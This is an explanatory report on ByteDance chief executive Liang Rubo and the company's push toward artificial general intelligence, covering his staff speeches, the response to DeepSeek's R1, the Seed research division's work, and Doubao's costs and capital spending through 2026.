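# Liang Rubo and ByteDance's pursuit of artificial general intelligence

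## Who Liang Rubo is, and why he said ByteDance was late to AI (up to 2024)

Liang Rubo is the chief executive of ByteDance, the Beijing internet company behind the short-video app TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. He founded the company in March 2012 with Zhang Yiming, a friend from university, and succeeded him as chief executive in 2021. ByteDance also owns the news app Toutiao, the office software Feishu (Lark abroad) and the cloud business Volcano Engine, and had about 120,000 employees in 2025. Its stated long-term goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can, though it has given no precise test for when it has reached that goal.

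In January 2024 Liang told his staff that ByteDance had been slow to notice large language models, the technology behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. He saw this as a sign that the company was becoming complacent, and much of what he has done about AI since then has been a response to that problem.

### From roommate to chief executive

Liang, born in 1983, graduated in software engineering from Nankai University in 2005, according to the Shanghai news site Shine. Zhang was his roommate there. *Meet Liang Rubo, the 'executor' and former roommate of Zhang Yiming* (Wu, 2021) reports that a thief stole the tower of Zhang's computer in 2002, and that Liang agreed when Zhang proposed that Liang pay for a new one and share the monitor. After university, Liang worked as an engineer at an electronics company, then joined Zhang in 2009 on a property-search business, 99fang. In 2012 the two rented a flat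 in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. They worked on 99fang during the day, and at night they and fewer than ten colleagues wrote the app that became Toutiao.

Zhang was the new company's chief executive and Liang its chief technology officer. In a letter that ByteDance (2021) published, Zhang recalled that Liang had finished his code for him, bought and installed servers, and drawn up hiring policies. According to CnTechPost's *Zhang Yiming steps down as CEO of ByteDance* (2021), Liang next led product development until 2016, then Lark and the engineers who build internal tools, and from 2020 human resources and management. Wu dates the last promotion to 2019 and adds that Liang had not reported directly to Zhang before then. Liang had almost no public profile, and before 2021 the press had quoted him directly only once, in 2014, as Zhang's old roommate.

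Zhang announced the succession on 20 May 2021, with a handover to run until the end of the year. He wrote that chief executives of maturing companies tend to spend their days on presentations and approvals and to fall back on ideas the company already has. He used himself as an example. He had followed machine learning closely before 2017, but since then he had mostly bookmarked articles, and he sometimes struggled to keep up in technology meetings. He thought Liang was better at managing people. Two investors read the change differently. *ByteDance Investors Say CEO Change Is Reaction to Beijing's Tech Crackdown*, by Osawa, Zhang and Oster, reports that they supported it and presents the founder's retreat as an unfortunate necessity while regulators were cracking down on China's technology companies. Both explanations could be true, and Zhang could hardly have given the second in his letter.

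Although Liang runs ByteDance, Zhang still controls it. He holds more than half of the voting rights, and in early 2024 he was serving as Liang's adviser, according to Feng (2024) in *ByteDance CEO wants to whip employees into shape*.

### What ByteDance was late to

A large language model is a type of mathematical function known as a neural network, with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it in stages. The first and largest is pre-training, in which the network works through vast amounts of text and predicts at each point what comes next. An algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. Nobody has to label the text by hand, so developers can use as much as they can collect and afford to process.

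After pre-training, a model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers use example answers, grading and practice problems to shape how it reasons and behaves. Some companies then keep the model's parameters private and sell access to it. Others, including DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up that jolted ByteDance in 2025, publish the parameters for anyone to download and run. Models released this way are called open-weight models.

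OpenAI released GPT-1, the first of its "generative pre-trained transformers", in 2018 and launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Liang's complaint concerns the four years in between, when anyone who read the research could follow the progress of these models but most of the public had never heard of them.

ByteDance already had experience with AI in that period. Its founding team taught itself enough to write Toutiao's first recommendation engine, as the company's Zhu Wenjia recalled in a December 2026 speech printed by 王 (2026), in *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*. A recommendation engine predicts what a person will want next from what that person has watched and liked. Zhu counted ByteDance among the first companies anywhere to build its main products on such algorithms. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance CEO berates staff for reacting too slowly to ChatGPT* credits this technology with helping to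 turn Musical.ly, which ByteDance bought in 2017 and merged with TikTok, into a worldwide hit. ByteDance had also had an AI research laboratory since 2016. It had the engineers, the computers and the habit of learning from data, but it had made no serious effort to model language at scale.

That effort began after ChatGPT's release. ByteDance founded Seed, its research division for foundation models (large general-purpose models that many products can share), in early 2023, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*. Liao and Zhu (2023), in *China's ByteDance Sets Up New Division Focusing on AI Applications*, describe recruitment starting that February and a language-model team of around ten people under the search division. Yet Pandaily's *ByteDance's All-In Strategy on AI Development* puts ByteDance's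 orders from the chipmaker Nvidia at more than $1 billion in the first half of 2023.

ByteDance launched Doubao, its AI assistant for China, in August 2023, and an overseas counterpart called Cici (now Dola) later that year. Baidu had launched its chatbot in March and Alibaba in April. In November, ByteDance was reported to be setting up a new division, Flow, to build AI products while Seed built the models. Zhu Wenjia, who already ran the model work, was to head Flow, and Hong Dingkun, a vice president, was to run its technology. ByteDance moved senior staff over from Lark and Douyin and, in the same weeks, cut back its games business, Nuverse. According to Pandaily's *ByteDance Gathers Multiple Executives to Increase AI R&D*, the Doubao and Cici teams had by then grown to around 50 people.

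ByteDance's haste got it into trouble with OpenAI. In December 2023 the technology site The Verge reported that ByteDance had used OpenAI's technology in developing its own model. ByteDance maintained that its use was legal. OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account while it investigated.

By the time Liang explained the delay the following month, ByteDance had begun to catch up. It had a research division, a product division, a chatbot and many chips on order.

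### The all-hands of 30 January 2024

Liang sets priorities at the all-hands, the company-wide staff meeting. He gave this one from Singapore, with employees around the world watching. *ByteDance Is Becoming Mediocre, CEO Says* (Lv, 2024) reported that his greatest worry was that ByteDance was becoming mediocre and could no longer make breakthroughs. He described mediocrity as inefficiency, slowness to see opportunities, and low standards.

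Liang gave two examples of inefficiency. One team had estimated that a task would take 1,000 man-days, but a closer review reduced the estimate to 15. Lim (2024), in *ByteDance CEO is mad at his employees for missing the AI wave*, took this detail from excerpts on the company's WeChat account. In the other example, a former employee told old colleagues that he had done six months of ByteDance work in one month at his new company. On standards, Liang pointed to the workforce's growth from 10,000 to more than 100,000 between 2019 and 2021, saying that efficiency had ended up 30% lower than that of other teams.

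Liang cited AI as an example of ByteDance's slowness. In the Reuters report *TikTok owner ByteDance's chief warns against mediocrity as AI disrupts*, Ye quotes him as saying that "discussions about GPT did not appear in our half-year tech review until 2023". Liang pointed out that GPT-1 dated from 2018 and that the companies that now had better models had started between 2018 and 2021. He contrasted ByteDance with start-ups whose people watch GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and move to buy or team up with a promising project as soon as it appears.

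He also promised to widen the gap in rewards between the strongest and weakest performers. The South China Morning Post expected the change to affect thousands of employees, some of whom were used to bonuses worth six months' salary.

Accounts of the year's priorities differ slightly. Feng, citing a person who attended, lists three: a stronger sense of crisis, more corporate social responsibility, and a focus on a few key businesses. Lv adds a fourth, entrepreneurial spirit. TechNode's *CEO states enhancing sense of crisis is primary goal for ByteDance* (2024), drawing on the Chinese outlet The Paper, also lists three, but replaces the sense of crisis with the mindset of a start-up's first day, and social responsibility with "community trust". The sense of crisis and the first-day mindset were most likely the same goal, described differently. "Always day one" was an old ByteDance motto that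 Liang credited to Zhang.

None of these lists includes AI. In his January 2024 speech, Liang used it as his most embarrassing example of a general failing, and TechNode's summary gives more space to competition in short video from Kuaishou and Tencent's WeChat Channels. The speech was not the moment ByteDance turned to AGI, though later events can make it look that way.

### How his words reached the public

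Liang was speaking to employees, so outsiders know his words through sources of varying reliability. The best is a text that ByteDance itself publishes, though a leak may come first. In 2021, Reuters had the news before the company posted the full text of Zhang's letter, according to Wang and Yang's *ByteDance founder to step down as CEO, hand over to college roommate*. The day after the 2024 all-hands, ByteDance posted excerpts on its social-media accounts. These are reliable for what they contain, but the company chose them. The account from Feng's attendee doesn't depend on the company's selection, though one listener's memory is a weaker basis for exact wording. Much other internal news comes out through Chinese outlets, above all LatePost, and reaches English readers second-hand. TechNode's *ByteDance launches Seed Edge for AI innovation aiming for AGI* (2025), for example, is a short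 digest of a LatePost report.

Translation introduces further differences, one of which matters. In Ye's version, Liang says that *GPT* was missing from the half-yearly technology review until 2023. In the versions from the South China Morning Post and Lim, staff only started talking about *ChatGPT* in 2023. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, so the delay they describe might be a matter of weeks, which is probably too short to explain the criticism. Ye's version makes the delay roughly five years. It is also narrower, since engineers may well have discussed GPT among themselves without it reaching a formal review. Ye's version is more reliable because it is a direct quotation and the mention of GPT-1 makes sense only if Liang was talking about GPT.

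Accounts differ in the same way on what the dates 2018 to 2021 refer to. Ye uses them for when the leading models were created, while Lv uses them for when the start-ups were founded. The phrase "late to AI party" appears in the headline of Bloomberg's *ByteDance Was Late to AI Party, CEO Says in All-Hands Meeting* (2024), but the article itself says only that Liang was "suggesting" ByteDance was late.

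*ByteDance's Slow AI Response Puts Chinese Internet Giant at a Disadvantage* (Lv, 2025) dates the remark about GPT to the all-hands meeting of 13 February 2025. Liang may have repeated it there, but Ye, Lim and an earlier article by Lv all reported it within days of the January 2024 meeting, so it dates from then.

### Was size the reason?

Liang said ByteDance was late to AI because it had grown large and lost its sensitivity to change. He had held a version of this view before ChatGPT existed. In a 2021 talk that the investment firm Source Code Capital published, he compared managers' urge to spell out company policy to gravity, because it pulls a company steadily towards more rules and eventually makes it rigid. That the late start in language models fitted a theory he already had is a reason to examine the evidence with some care.

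Most of this evidence has nothing to do with AI. The task that shrank from 1,000 man-days to 15 is better evidence of a heavily padded estimate than of slow work, and the story of the man who did six months' work in one month is a single anecdote. Only the absence of GPT discussions from the company's formal reviews bears directly on the late start. It shows that the reviews overlooked the technology, but not why.

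Size alone is a poor explanation for ByteDance's lateness, because Baidu and Alibaba were also large, and older, yet both released chatbots four or five months before Doubao. Other Chinese technology bosses were also scolding their staff that winter, and they usually blamed complacency, whatever the particular failure. Tencent's Pony Ma complained about games the day before Liang spoke, and Richard Liu of JD.com and Jack Ma of Alibaba had also issued warnings.

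Zhang's 2021 letter suggests a more specific cause. Zhang, the founder, whose interest in machine learning had shaped the company, stopped keeping up with the field after 2017, just before GPT-1 was released. He was chief executive for almost all of the 2018 to 2021 period that Liang singled out. Liang took over at the end of that period, after running human resources during part of the hiring surge he now blamed. If ByteDance depended on one or two people at the top to notice new technology, their distraction would have hurt it badly whatever its size.

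Past success may also have contributed. Better recommendations could improve an app at once, and ByteDance could measure the gain in viewing time, whereas GPT-1 improved nothing that ByteDance sold. Ye notes that the company's nickname was "App Factory". A company organised around releasing apps quickly had little reason to spend years on a technology with no immediate use in an app. This is conjecture, but it would explain why ByteDance was so early to recommendation and so late to language models, which Liang's version does not.

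Zhang had resumed his reading. The South China Morning Post's *AI takes priority at TikTok owner ByteDance* relayed Chinese press reports that he spent most of his energy on AI in 2023 and read OpenAI's papers late into the night. A source close to the company told the newspaper that by February 2024, he and other influential people there regarded AI as a battle ByteDance must not lose. People with access to internal briefings said that Liang's three objectives in generative AI for that quarter were to recruit more AI specialists, improve the organisation, and strengthen fundamental research.

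## The reply to DeepSeek and the turn to research, 2025

At the start of 2025, ByteDance's Doubao was the most popular AI assistant in China. Pandaily's *ByteDance Launches Seed Edge, Doubling Down on AGI Research* reported that it had far more daily users than the app in second place. Then DeepSeek, a start-up financed entirely by the hedge fund High-Flyer, overtook Doubao in less than three weeks.

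DeepSeek launched its app on 11 January and its new model, R1, on 20 January. By Lv's account, the app topped Apple's free download charts in China and the United States on 27 January and passed Doubao the next day. Within 21 days of its launch it had more than 20 million daily users, second only to ChatGPT worldwide. Lv gives no figure for Doubao, but the ranking implies that it had fewer.

Doubao won back its lead and had 172 million monthly users by September, according to Caixin Global's *Why ByteDance Matters More Than DeepSeek in the Global AI Race* (2026). Liang was more troubled that a much smaller company had built a better model.

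### How R1 reasons

A language model produces text in small units called tokens and does roughly the same amount of computation for each one. Writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, therefore lets it do more computation before it answers, and it can refer back to earlier results. For example, to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5, a model can write that there are 33 multiples of 3, 20 multiples of 5 and 6 multiples of both, so the total is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. A model that answers immediately has to work all of this out before its first token.

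Developers could already get short chains of reasoning by asking for them. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, which it released in September 2024, to produce long ones. In a simple version of this training, the model attempts the same problem eight times. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives the attempt a score of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If three attempts succeed, the average score is 0.375, so each success is 0.625 above average and each failure is 0.375 below it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts, including their intermediate steps, more likely and the failures less likely.

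DeepSeek said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning for R1, with very little labelled data. In this kind of training, nobody has to grade the individual steps. The model comes to check results and abandon dead ends more often because attempts that include these steps succeed more often.

This works best where a machine can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models until March 2026, later described it as training a model to be correct instead of merely plausible, according to TMTPost's *离职阿里后,林俊旸首次复盘千问得失*. He also stressed that it takes a lot of engineering, because the developer must run the model at scale and check a large number of answers quickly.

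Long chains also let developers improve results after training by using more computation on each question, called test-time compute. Until then they had relied mainly on scaling, which means increasing a model's size, training data and computing power together. A reasoning model tends to be more accurate on hard problems when it thinks for longer, though its answers are slower and cost more.

OpenAI had kept its training method largely secret. In an essay reprinted in NetEase's *林俊旸离职后首发长文*, Lin Junyang wrote that DeepSeek's R1 proved other companies could reproduce this kind of training and scale it up. This was awkward for ByteDance, which had far more money and staff than DeepSeek.

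### The all-hands of 13 February 2025

Liang addressed R1 at the company-wide meeting on 13 February. Lv paraphrases nearly everything he said, but the argument is clear. He pointed out that DeepSeek had not invented long chains of thought, since OpenAI had released a model that used them in September 2024. ByteDance had recognised this as a major shift but responded too slowly. Liang thought it could have achieved similar results earlier if it had paid more attention.

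This failure differed from the one he had described in January 2024. ByteDance's technology reviews had not discussed GPT until 2023, whereas the company knew about o1 but didn't act fast enough.

The podcast *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab* helps explain why. In it, someone who joined Seed in early 2025 tells the interviewer, Chang Che, that the department had spent 2024 trying to catch up with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of reasoning. By December the team believed that, by its own standard, it had succeeded, but OpenAI had already moved past that target with o1, released three months earlier. After R1, "basically the entire department" was working on reinforcement learning and a thinking model of its own.

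ByteDance already had its own model in development, however, and released Doubao-1.5-pro on 22 January, two days after R1 came out. *TikTok owner ByteDance, DeepSeek lead Chinese push in AI reasoning* (Mo and Goh, 2025) reported the company's claim that the model beat o1 on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. But this was one test of the company's own choosing, and the rush that followed suggests that Seed's staff didn't think the model was good enough.

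Liang set three goals for 2025: to pursue the upper limit of intelligence (智能上限), to explore new forms of interaction, and to increase economies of scale. The first means building the most capable AI possible, and he said it took priority over the number of daily users of any one product, including Doubao. He expected this priority to encourage more experiments and to stop ByteDance from overlooking important technical milestones.

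There is some logic to Liang's reasoning. Managers who judge an app by its daily users have little reason to add a model that thinks for a minute before it replies, at least until a competitor makes such a model popular. If they also set research priorities, they will probably neglect it. But his reasoning also came at a convenient time, since Doubao had just lost its lead in daily users.

He also replaced the previous year's slogan, "sense of crisis", with "pragmatic romance", a phrase Zhang had introduced at the company's 2019 anniversary celebration. AI now came first among the company's priorities, though it had not appeared in those published for 2024.

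### Rebuilding Seed

Within days of the meeting, Wu Yonghui became ByteDance's new head of fundamental research. He had spent 17 years at Google, where he was a vice president and one of the main researchers behind its Gemini models, two ByteDance employees told The Information. He reported directly to Liang, as did TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew. Caixin Global's *ByteDance Unveils Doubao 2.0 AI Model to Tackle Complex Tasks* (2026) dates his recruitment to mid-February. ByteDance had probably been trying to recruit him since before R1, because companies rarely hire someone that senior in under a month.

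Until then, Zhu Wenjia had led all of Seed. According to TechNode's *Former Google DeepMind VP joins ByteDance as Seed team research lead* (2025), Wu took over basic infrastructure and algorithm design, in a role close to chief scientist, and several technical leaders moved from Zhu's team to Wu's. Zhu kept model applications, so Wu was not responsible for products. Both reported to Liang.

The other change came before the all-hands, on 23 January, when ByteDance launched Seed Edge, a programme within Seed for long-term research towards AGI. The timing, three days after R1, was mostly coincidence, though it makes the launch look like a reply to DeepSeek. Pandaily describes market rumours of a ByteDance research institute in the second half of 2024, to which the company responded that it planned to strengthen research but had not decided on a separate institution.

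Pandaily also gives Zhang much of the credit. Feng Jiashi, a ByteDance researcher and former professor at the National University of Singapore, had been coaching Zhang on AI since 2023. By the end of that year, Zhang was visiting researchers who had written important papers, including doctoral students, one by one. He seems to have spent more than a year preparing for the turn to research that Liang announced.

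In *Embarking on the Unknown Frontiers of AI* (2025), ByteDance Seed set out five directions for Seed Edge:

- improving reasoning, including reinforcement learning with as much computing power as pre-training
- building models that learn about the world from raw data and not only through language
- designing models to suit the next generation of chips
- finding alternatives to the standard ways of training, such as predicting the next token
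- finding whatever can be scaled up after pre-training and test-time compute

The list cites o1 as evidence for the first direction and doesn't mention DeepSeek. Several of these projects could easily fail, and in the fourth, researchers question the method that all of ByteDance's language models depend on.

Seed Edge began as a virtual team, without a department of its own. ByteDance promised its members dedicated computing power and longer evaluation periods. On its current *Seed Edge* page, ByteDance Seed also offers "no OKRs or semi-annual reviews". OKRs, or objectives and key results, are the targets the company uses to manage its staff. Seed Edge's researchers were therefore exempt from the reviews that Liang's plan for more unequal rewards relied on, presumably because six months is too short to tell whether an idea is bad or just needs more work.

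The programme has also become somewhat less adventurous, judging by its page, which now lists four areas. The page no longer has separate headings for new ways of training or the search for the next kind of scaling, and it has added AI agents, a more immediately useful subject. Some of the earlier work continues under other names, such as research on models that keep learning while in use.

According to 邓 and 张's *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (2026), Seed's staff also have their own incentive scheme, known as "Doubao shares". This lets ByteDance reward its AI researchers separately from its other employees, which matters when competitors are trying to hire them.

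### What the research produced

ByteDance soon caught up in reasoning, at least in Chinese. In *LLM Reasoning*, a 2025 comparison of 36 models from the University of Hong Kong's business school, the thinking version of Doubao 1.5 Pro came first overall, narrowly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 in its automatic mode. The test used only text-based tasks in Chinese, and OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each scored highest in one of its main parts. The result was good, but it relied on a method that OpenAI had introduced and DeepSeek had reproduced, and Liang wanted ByteDance to find such methods itself.

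ByteDance published more than 100 AI papers in 2024. Microsoft had about as many at a single conference, NeurIPS, and Google had more than 120 there. But paper counts are a crude measure, and two of Seed's ideas deserve a closer look.

The first is Hyper-Connections, which Seed proposed in late 2024. Nearly all large language models are transformers, in which text passes through a stack of layers. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each layer reads the list, calculates a change and adds it:

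new list = old list + change calculated by the layer

This running total is called the residual stream, and later layers depend on it for the results of earlier ones. In his December 2026 speech, printed in full in 凤凰网科技's *字节Seed首次系统披露AGI路线* (2026), Zhu said that Seed saw a bottleneck here and wanted to widen it. Hyper-Connections replace the single stream with several parallel ones. The model learns how to blend them into each layer's input and how to distribute the layer's output among them. The model can therefore carry more information to later layers without making every layer larger.

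Zhu reported that this made training converge 1.8 times as fast on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialised sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. That figure is ByteDance's own, but DeepSeek developed the idea further, under the name mHC, and used it in its V4 model. DeepSeek's use of the idea is more persuasive evidence, because a competitor has little reason to build its main model around something that doesn't work.

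Ouro, which Seed Edge researchers released in October 2025, passes each token through the same stack of layers repeatedly, where an ordinary transformer does so only once. A 24-layer stack used four times, for example, does as many layer calculations as a 96-layer stack, but needs memory for the parameters of only 24 layers.

Like a chain of thought, looping gives the model more computation before it answers. But the extra computation happens in the model's internal numbers rather than in written steps, so people can't read it. Zhu expects more of models' thinking to move out of readable text. Late in 2025 Seed went further with a design called Recycler, which reuses the internal numbers behind each token to reduce the information lost when a model reasons in words.

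Ouro consists of four small models, so its results don't establish that looping helps in models as large as ByteDance's main ones. 邓 and 张 mention reports from almost a year later that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a similar architecture. If those reports are correct, Seed Edge was early to explore an important idea.

ByteDance's turn to research in 2025 built on work that Seed had already begun. Seed had proposed Hyper-Connections before R1 appeared, and Zhu dates its first work on looped models to 2024. Liang gave this research a higher priority, a senior leader and some protection from deadlines. Ouro is the clearest case of a project that may have benefited.

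### What ByteDance shared

Seed gave away some of its most useful work, including VeRL, software it released in 2024 for the kind of reinforcement learning that reasoning models need. This training alternates between generating attempts and updating the model, and VeRL reduces the time that expensive chips sit idle in between. According to Zhu, few people saw its value at first, but it became one of the standard open tools for this training. ByteDance had published a good tool for training reasoning models before DeepSeek embarrassed it with such a model, so its slowness had more to do with its choice of work than with its engineers' ability.

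In April 2025, Seed also released Multi-SWE-bench, a test of whether models can fix problems in software written in several programming languages. Later that year it released Seed-OSS, a family of open-weight language models. Zhu said that ByteDance had pre-trained these models on Chinese-made chips. That gave the company practice for larger training runs on such chips, but it doesn't show that the chips can yet replace Nvidia's for ByteDance's biggest models.

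DeepSeek was more open than ByteDance with its most commercially important models. It had committed to publishing all its models, and businesses could use R1 for free. ByteDance published tools, papers and smaller models but sold access to its main Doubao models through Volcano Engine. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, which put basic technology ahead of commercial products, while ByteDance had a cloud business that earned money from its models.

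Keeping the best models closed limited research, because outsiders could not study how they worked or build on them. Even ByteDance's own published work sometimes relied on a competitor's open models. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, ByteDance Seed offers add-ons that help a model handle long texts, and several are made for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

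## Doubao, spending and reorganisation, 2026

In February 2025, Liang had put the pursuit of intelligence ahead of Doubao's daily user numbers. At the all-hands meeting on 29 January 2026, he made the Doubao/Dola assistant the company's main target and the first priority under the year's theme, "climbing high peaks" (勇攀高峰).

### The January all-hands

Liang told staff that ByteDance's foundation models were among the best in China and its image and video models among the best anywhere. Doubao was gaining users quickly and had improved but still lagged behind the world's top assistants, according to Sun (2026) in *ByteDance CEO Says the Company's Primary Focus is Doubao/Dola AI*.

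He drew the theme from a short history of the industry. A great opportunity comes along every 15 to 20 years, he said, and the PC, the web and mobile had each been bigger than the one before. Companies that had climbed one peak often had a better chance at the next, as Apple and Google did with mobile. But the time available was shrinking. The PC contest lasted more than a decade, while the iPhone and Android had clearly won in mobile by 2011, four years after the iPhone's launch.

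The history is selective. Microsoft won in PCs but lost in mobile, and OpenAI had reached no earlier peak when it released ChatGPT. But the point about timing explains Liang's urgency. If the contest over assistants, which ChatGPT began in November 2022, lasts as long as the one over smartphones did, it will be over by about the end of 2026.

He also promised to keep pay "ahead of top-tier levels" in every market where ByteDance hires. In December 2025 the company had told employees that the bonus pool for that year's appraisals, including share options, would grow by 35%, and that it would raise the minimum and maximum pay at every job level. Liang had talked in 2024 about dividing rewards more unequally, and he was now also increasing the total to attract and keep more of the best people.

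Sun reports no direct explanation for the change from the previous year. Liang came closest to one when he said that a model's abilities become comprehensive only if the company does well with both consumer assistants and model-as-a-service (MaaS), Volcano Engine's sale of access to models by the token. He said that succeeding at both would push the boundaries of intelligence. This makes some sense, since people ask assistants about almost anything, and businesses stop paying for a model that can't do a particular job.

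He also said that getting ByteDance's models to the front of the industry mattered most. So the two years' goals are compatible if the 2026 target is the assistant's quality, but much less so if it is the number of users. The goals still compete for resources. LatePost reported in June that Doubao would use even more computing power if ByteDance could get more Nvidia chips for training and more Chinese chips for running models.

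### The case Liang made in public

On 23 June, at Volcano Engine's customer conference, Force, Liang said that AI's influence was at least equal to that of the PC, the web and mobile. According to 信報's *AI丨字節跳動持續收縮業務寬度 重點聚焦AI* (2026), he said ByteDance had therefore been narrowing its range of businesses for several years to concentrate on AI, and within AI on better models. MaaS had become one of the company's basic businesses. In *梁汝波：字节跳动2026年将“攀登AI高峰*, 王 (2026) quotes him as calling the AI peak the most important thing for ByteDance at present, although he thought the industry was still at an early stage.

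The narrowing was real. ByteDance had sold Moonton, the core of its games business, for $6 billion.

Liang had expanded his comparison by 15 September, when he said at an event for Feishu and Doubao's new office product that AI was the fourth peak in IT in the past 50 years and far higher than the previous three, according to 新浪财经's *字节跳动CEO梁汝波：过去50年IT领域共出现四次发展高峰* (2026). He also promised more resources for the enterprise market now that AI agents, which use other software to carry out multi-step tasks, had become practical. Yicai Global's *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature* (2026) reports his view that agents, models and collaboration software must be closely integrated.

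Both audiences were potential buyers, so the change from "at least equal" to "far higher" may partly have been a sales pitch. ByteDance's spending is better evidence of what Liang believes.

### Capital spending and profit

ByteDance is privately held, and most figures for its spending come from unnamed sources. According to the DoNews column *梁汝波相信AI还是字节人？* (2026), its capital spending on AI, which covers lasting assets such as chips and data centres, exceeded 150 billion yuan (a little over $20 billion) in 2025.

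Estimates of ByteDance's capital spending for 2026 differ widely. On 9 May, Feng (2026) reported that the company had raised its budget by at least 25% and would spend a larger share of it on Chinese chips. Other outlets, citing the South China Morning Post, put the new total at more than 200 billion yuan, or about $30 billion. Some of the increase went to higher memory prices rather than extra capacity.

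Bloomberg's figure is more than twice as large. In *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*, 丁 (2026) cites Bloomberg's report that ByteDance was discussing spending up to $70 billion in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, and adds that spending could reach $100 billion in 2027 if business conditions stay good. The two estimates for 2026 needn't conflict, because the newspaper described a budget in May and Bloomberg described the upper end of a later discussion. Even $70 billion would be less than half the average for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which expect to spend about $725 billion combined in 2026.

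ByteDance also sought to borrow $20 billion from banks in June and had secured $29.6 billion by early September, its largest loan from outside mainland China. The starting interest rate was 0.68 percentage points above the benchmark, compared with 0.85 on its previous offshore borrowing.

That confidence looks odd given the report in Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026) that net profit fell by more than 70% in 2025 as AI spending rose. Yang's *ByteDance profit drops over 70% as AI spending surges* gave the same account, citing a person familiar with the matter. Li Liang, a vice president at Douyin, replied that the fall came mainly from changes in preferred stock and option costs. Without them, he said, both revenue and profit had grown, according to The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending*.

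Li's explanation is more convincing. Under accounting rules, investors' preferred shares can count as a debt owed to them. As the company becomes more valuable, this debt grows, and the company records the increase as a loss even though it has paid out no cash. A company that earned $40 billion while its preferred shares gained $30 billion in value could report a profit of only $10 billion. Capital spending reduces profit more gradually. If a company buys $20 billion of servers and spreads the cost over five years, it deducts only $4 billion a year.

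Other reports also show a healthy 2025. In December, Bloomberg's *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025* (2025) put profit for the first three quarters at about $40 billion. 董's *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元* cites later figures from The Information, which reported that full-year profit rose 27% to $42 billion on revenue of about $200 billion. These figures probably leave out the changes that Li described.

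AI spending shows more clearly in ByteDance's 2026 results. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* reported that first-half profit fell by a single-digit percentage while revenue rose by around 30%. 董 puts that revenue at about $120 billion, which makes profit roughly 17% of revenue, down from 21% in 2025.

### What a free assistant costs

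Doubao passed 100 million daily users in December 2025. TechNode's *ByteDance’s Doubao reaches 100M DAU with minimal marketing spend* (2025) cited insiders who said no other ByteDance product had reached that number so cheaply. By June 2026, Doubao had 382 million monthly users, up from 345 million in March.

Use of the underlying models grew even faster. They processed more than 50 trillion tokens a day in December, 120 trillion in March (杨, 2026, *国产AI日均词元调用量激增*) and 180 trillion in June. These totals include calls from Volcano Engine's business customers, so they don't measure use of the assistant alone.

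The best figures on Doubao come from LatePost. 高 and 陈 (2026), in *字节豆包日收入不足百万，Seedance毛利率达70%*, reported on 16 June that Doubao had more than 200 million daily users and earned less than 1 million yuan a day, or less than 0.005 yuan per user, mostly from commissions on shopping. They estimated its computing costs in May at tens of millions of yuan a day, based on Volcano Engine's public prices, the models' profit margins and users' habits.

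Text chat costs a few hundredths of a yuan for the 15 to 20 minutes that an average user spends on Doubao each day. At 0.03 yuan each, 200 million users would cost 6 million yuan a day, already at least six times the revenue. Reasoning, image recognition, and voice and video calls cost several times as much as text, and sometimes dozens of times as much.

LatePost also reported that Seedance, ByteDance's video-generation model, was bringing in more than 1 billion yuan a month, roughly enough to offset Doubao's computing costs. This implies Doubao cost about 33 million yuan a day, or 12 billion yuan ($1.8 billion) a year, excluding model training. The annual figure is around 4% of the 2025 profit that The Information reported, so ByteDance can afford it. But Douyin's costs per user fall as its audience grows, whereas every additional question to Doubao needs more computation. If people use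 Doubao for harder tasks, its losses could grow even without new users.

The comparison with Seedance makes ByteDance's finances look somewhat better than they are. LatePost put Seedance's gross margin at 70%, so 1 billion yuan of sales leaves about 700 million to put toward Doubao's costs. Tan Dai, who runs Volcano Engine, said on 23 June that every Seedance revenue figure in circulation was too high, according to *2亿人用不活一个豆包* (摩根商研所, 2026).

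Tan said that more than half of Volcano Engine's MaaS revenue this year had come from Seedance, according to KrASIA's *How Seedance put ByteDance back in the AI race*. Estimates of ByteDance's annualised revenue from models reach $4 billion, which is a projection of a recent period's revenue over a full year. LatePost's figure of $2 billion for Seedance makes that total plausible, but it would mean that ByteDance's best AI business was selling video tools to companies, many of them makers of short dramas.

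### The paid tiers

On 24 June ByteDance launched paid versions of Doubao at 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month. Basic functions stayed free. Subscribers got more of the features that use a lot of computing power, such as office tasks and an expert mode. Charging only for heavier use matches price to cost better than charging everyone, because someone who asks a few short questions a day costs ByteDance very little.

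Some users threatened to uninstall the app if it charged. Huxiu's *字节开始跟你算账了* (2026) identified a more serious problem: many of Doubao's users are students and older people with little use for professional features, while the professionals who might pay often find competitors better. Chinese users were willing to pay an average of 48.3 yuan a month for AI, well below the price of the cheapest paid tier.

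ByteDance would need almost 15 million subscribers paying 68 yuan each, about 4% of Doubao's monthly users, to bring in 1 billion yuan a month. It would need more once costs are counted, since subscribers use the most expensive features. ByteDance seems not to have expected that many soon. Huxiu reported that the share of users who pay would not be a core target in 2026, and that the company saw the subscriptions partly as a way to improve its agents.

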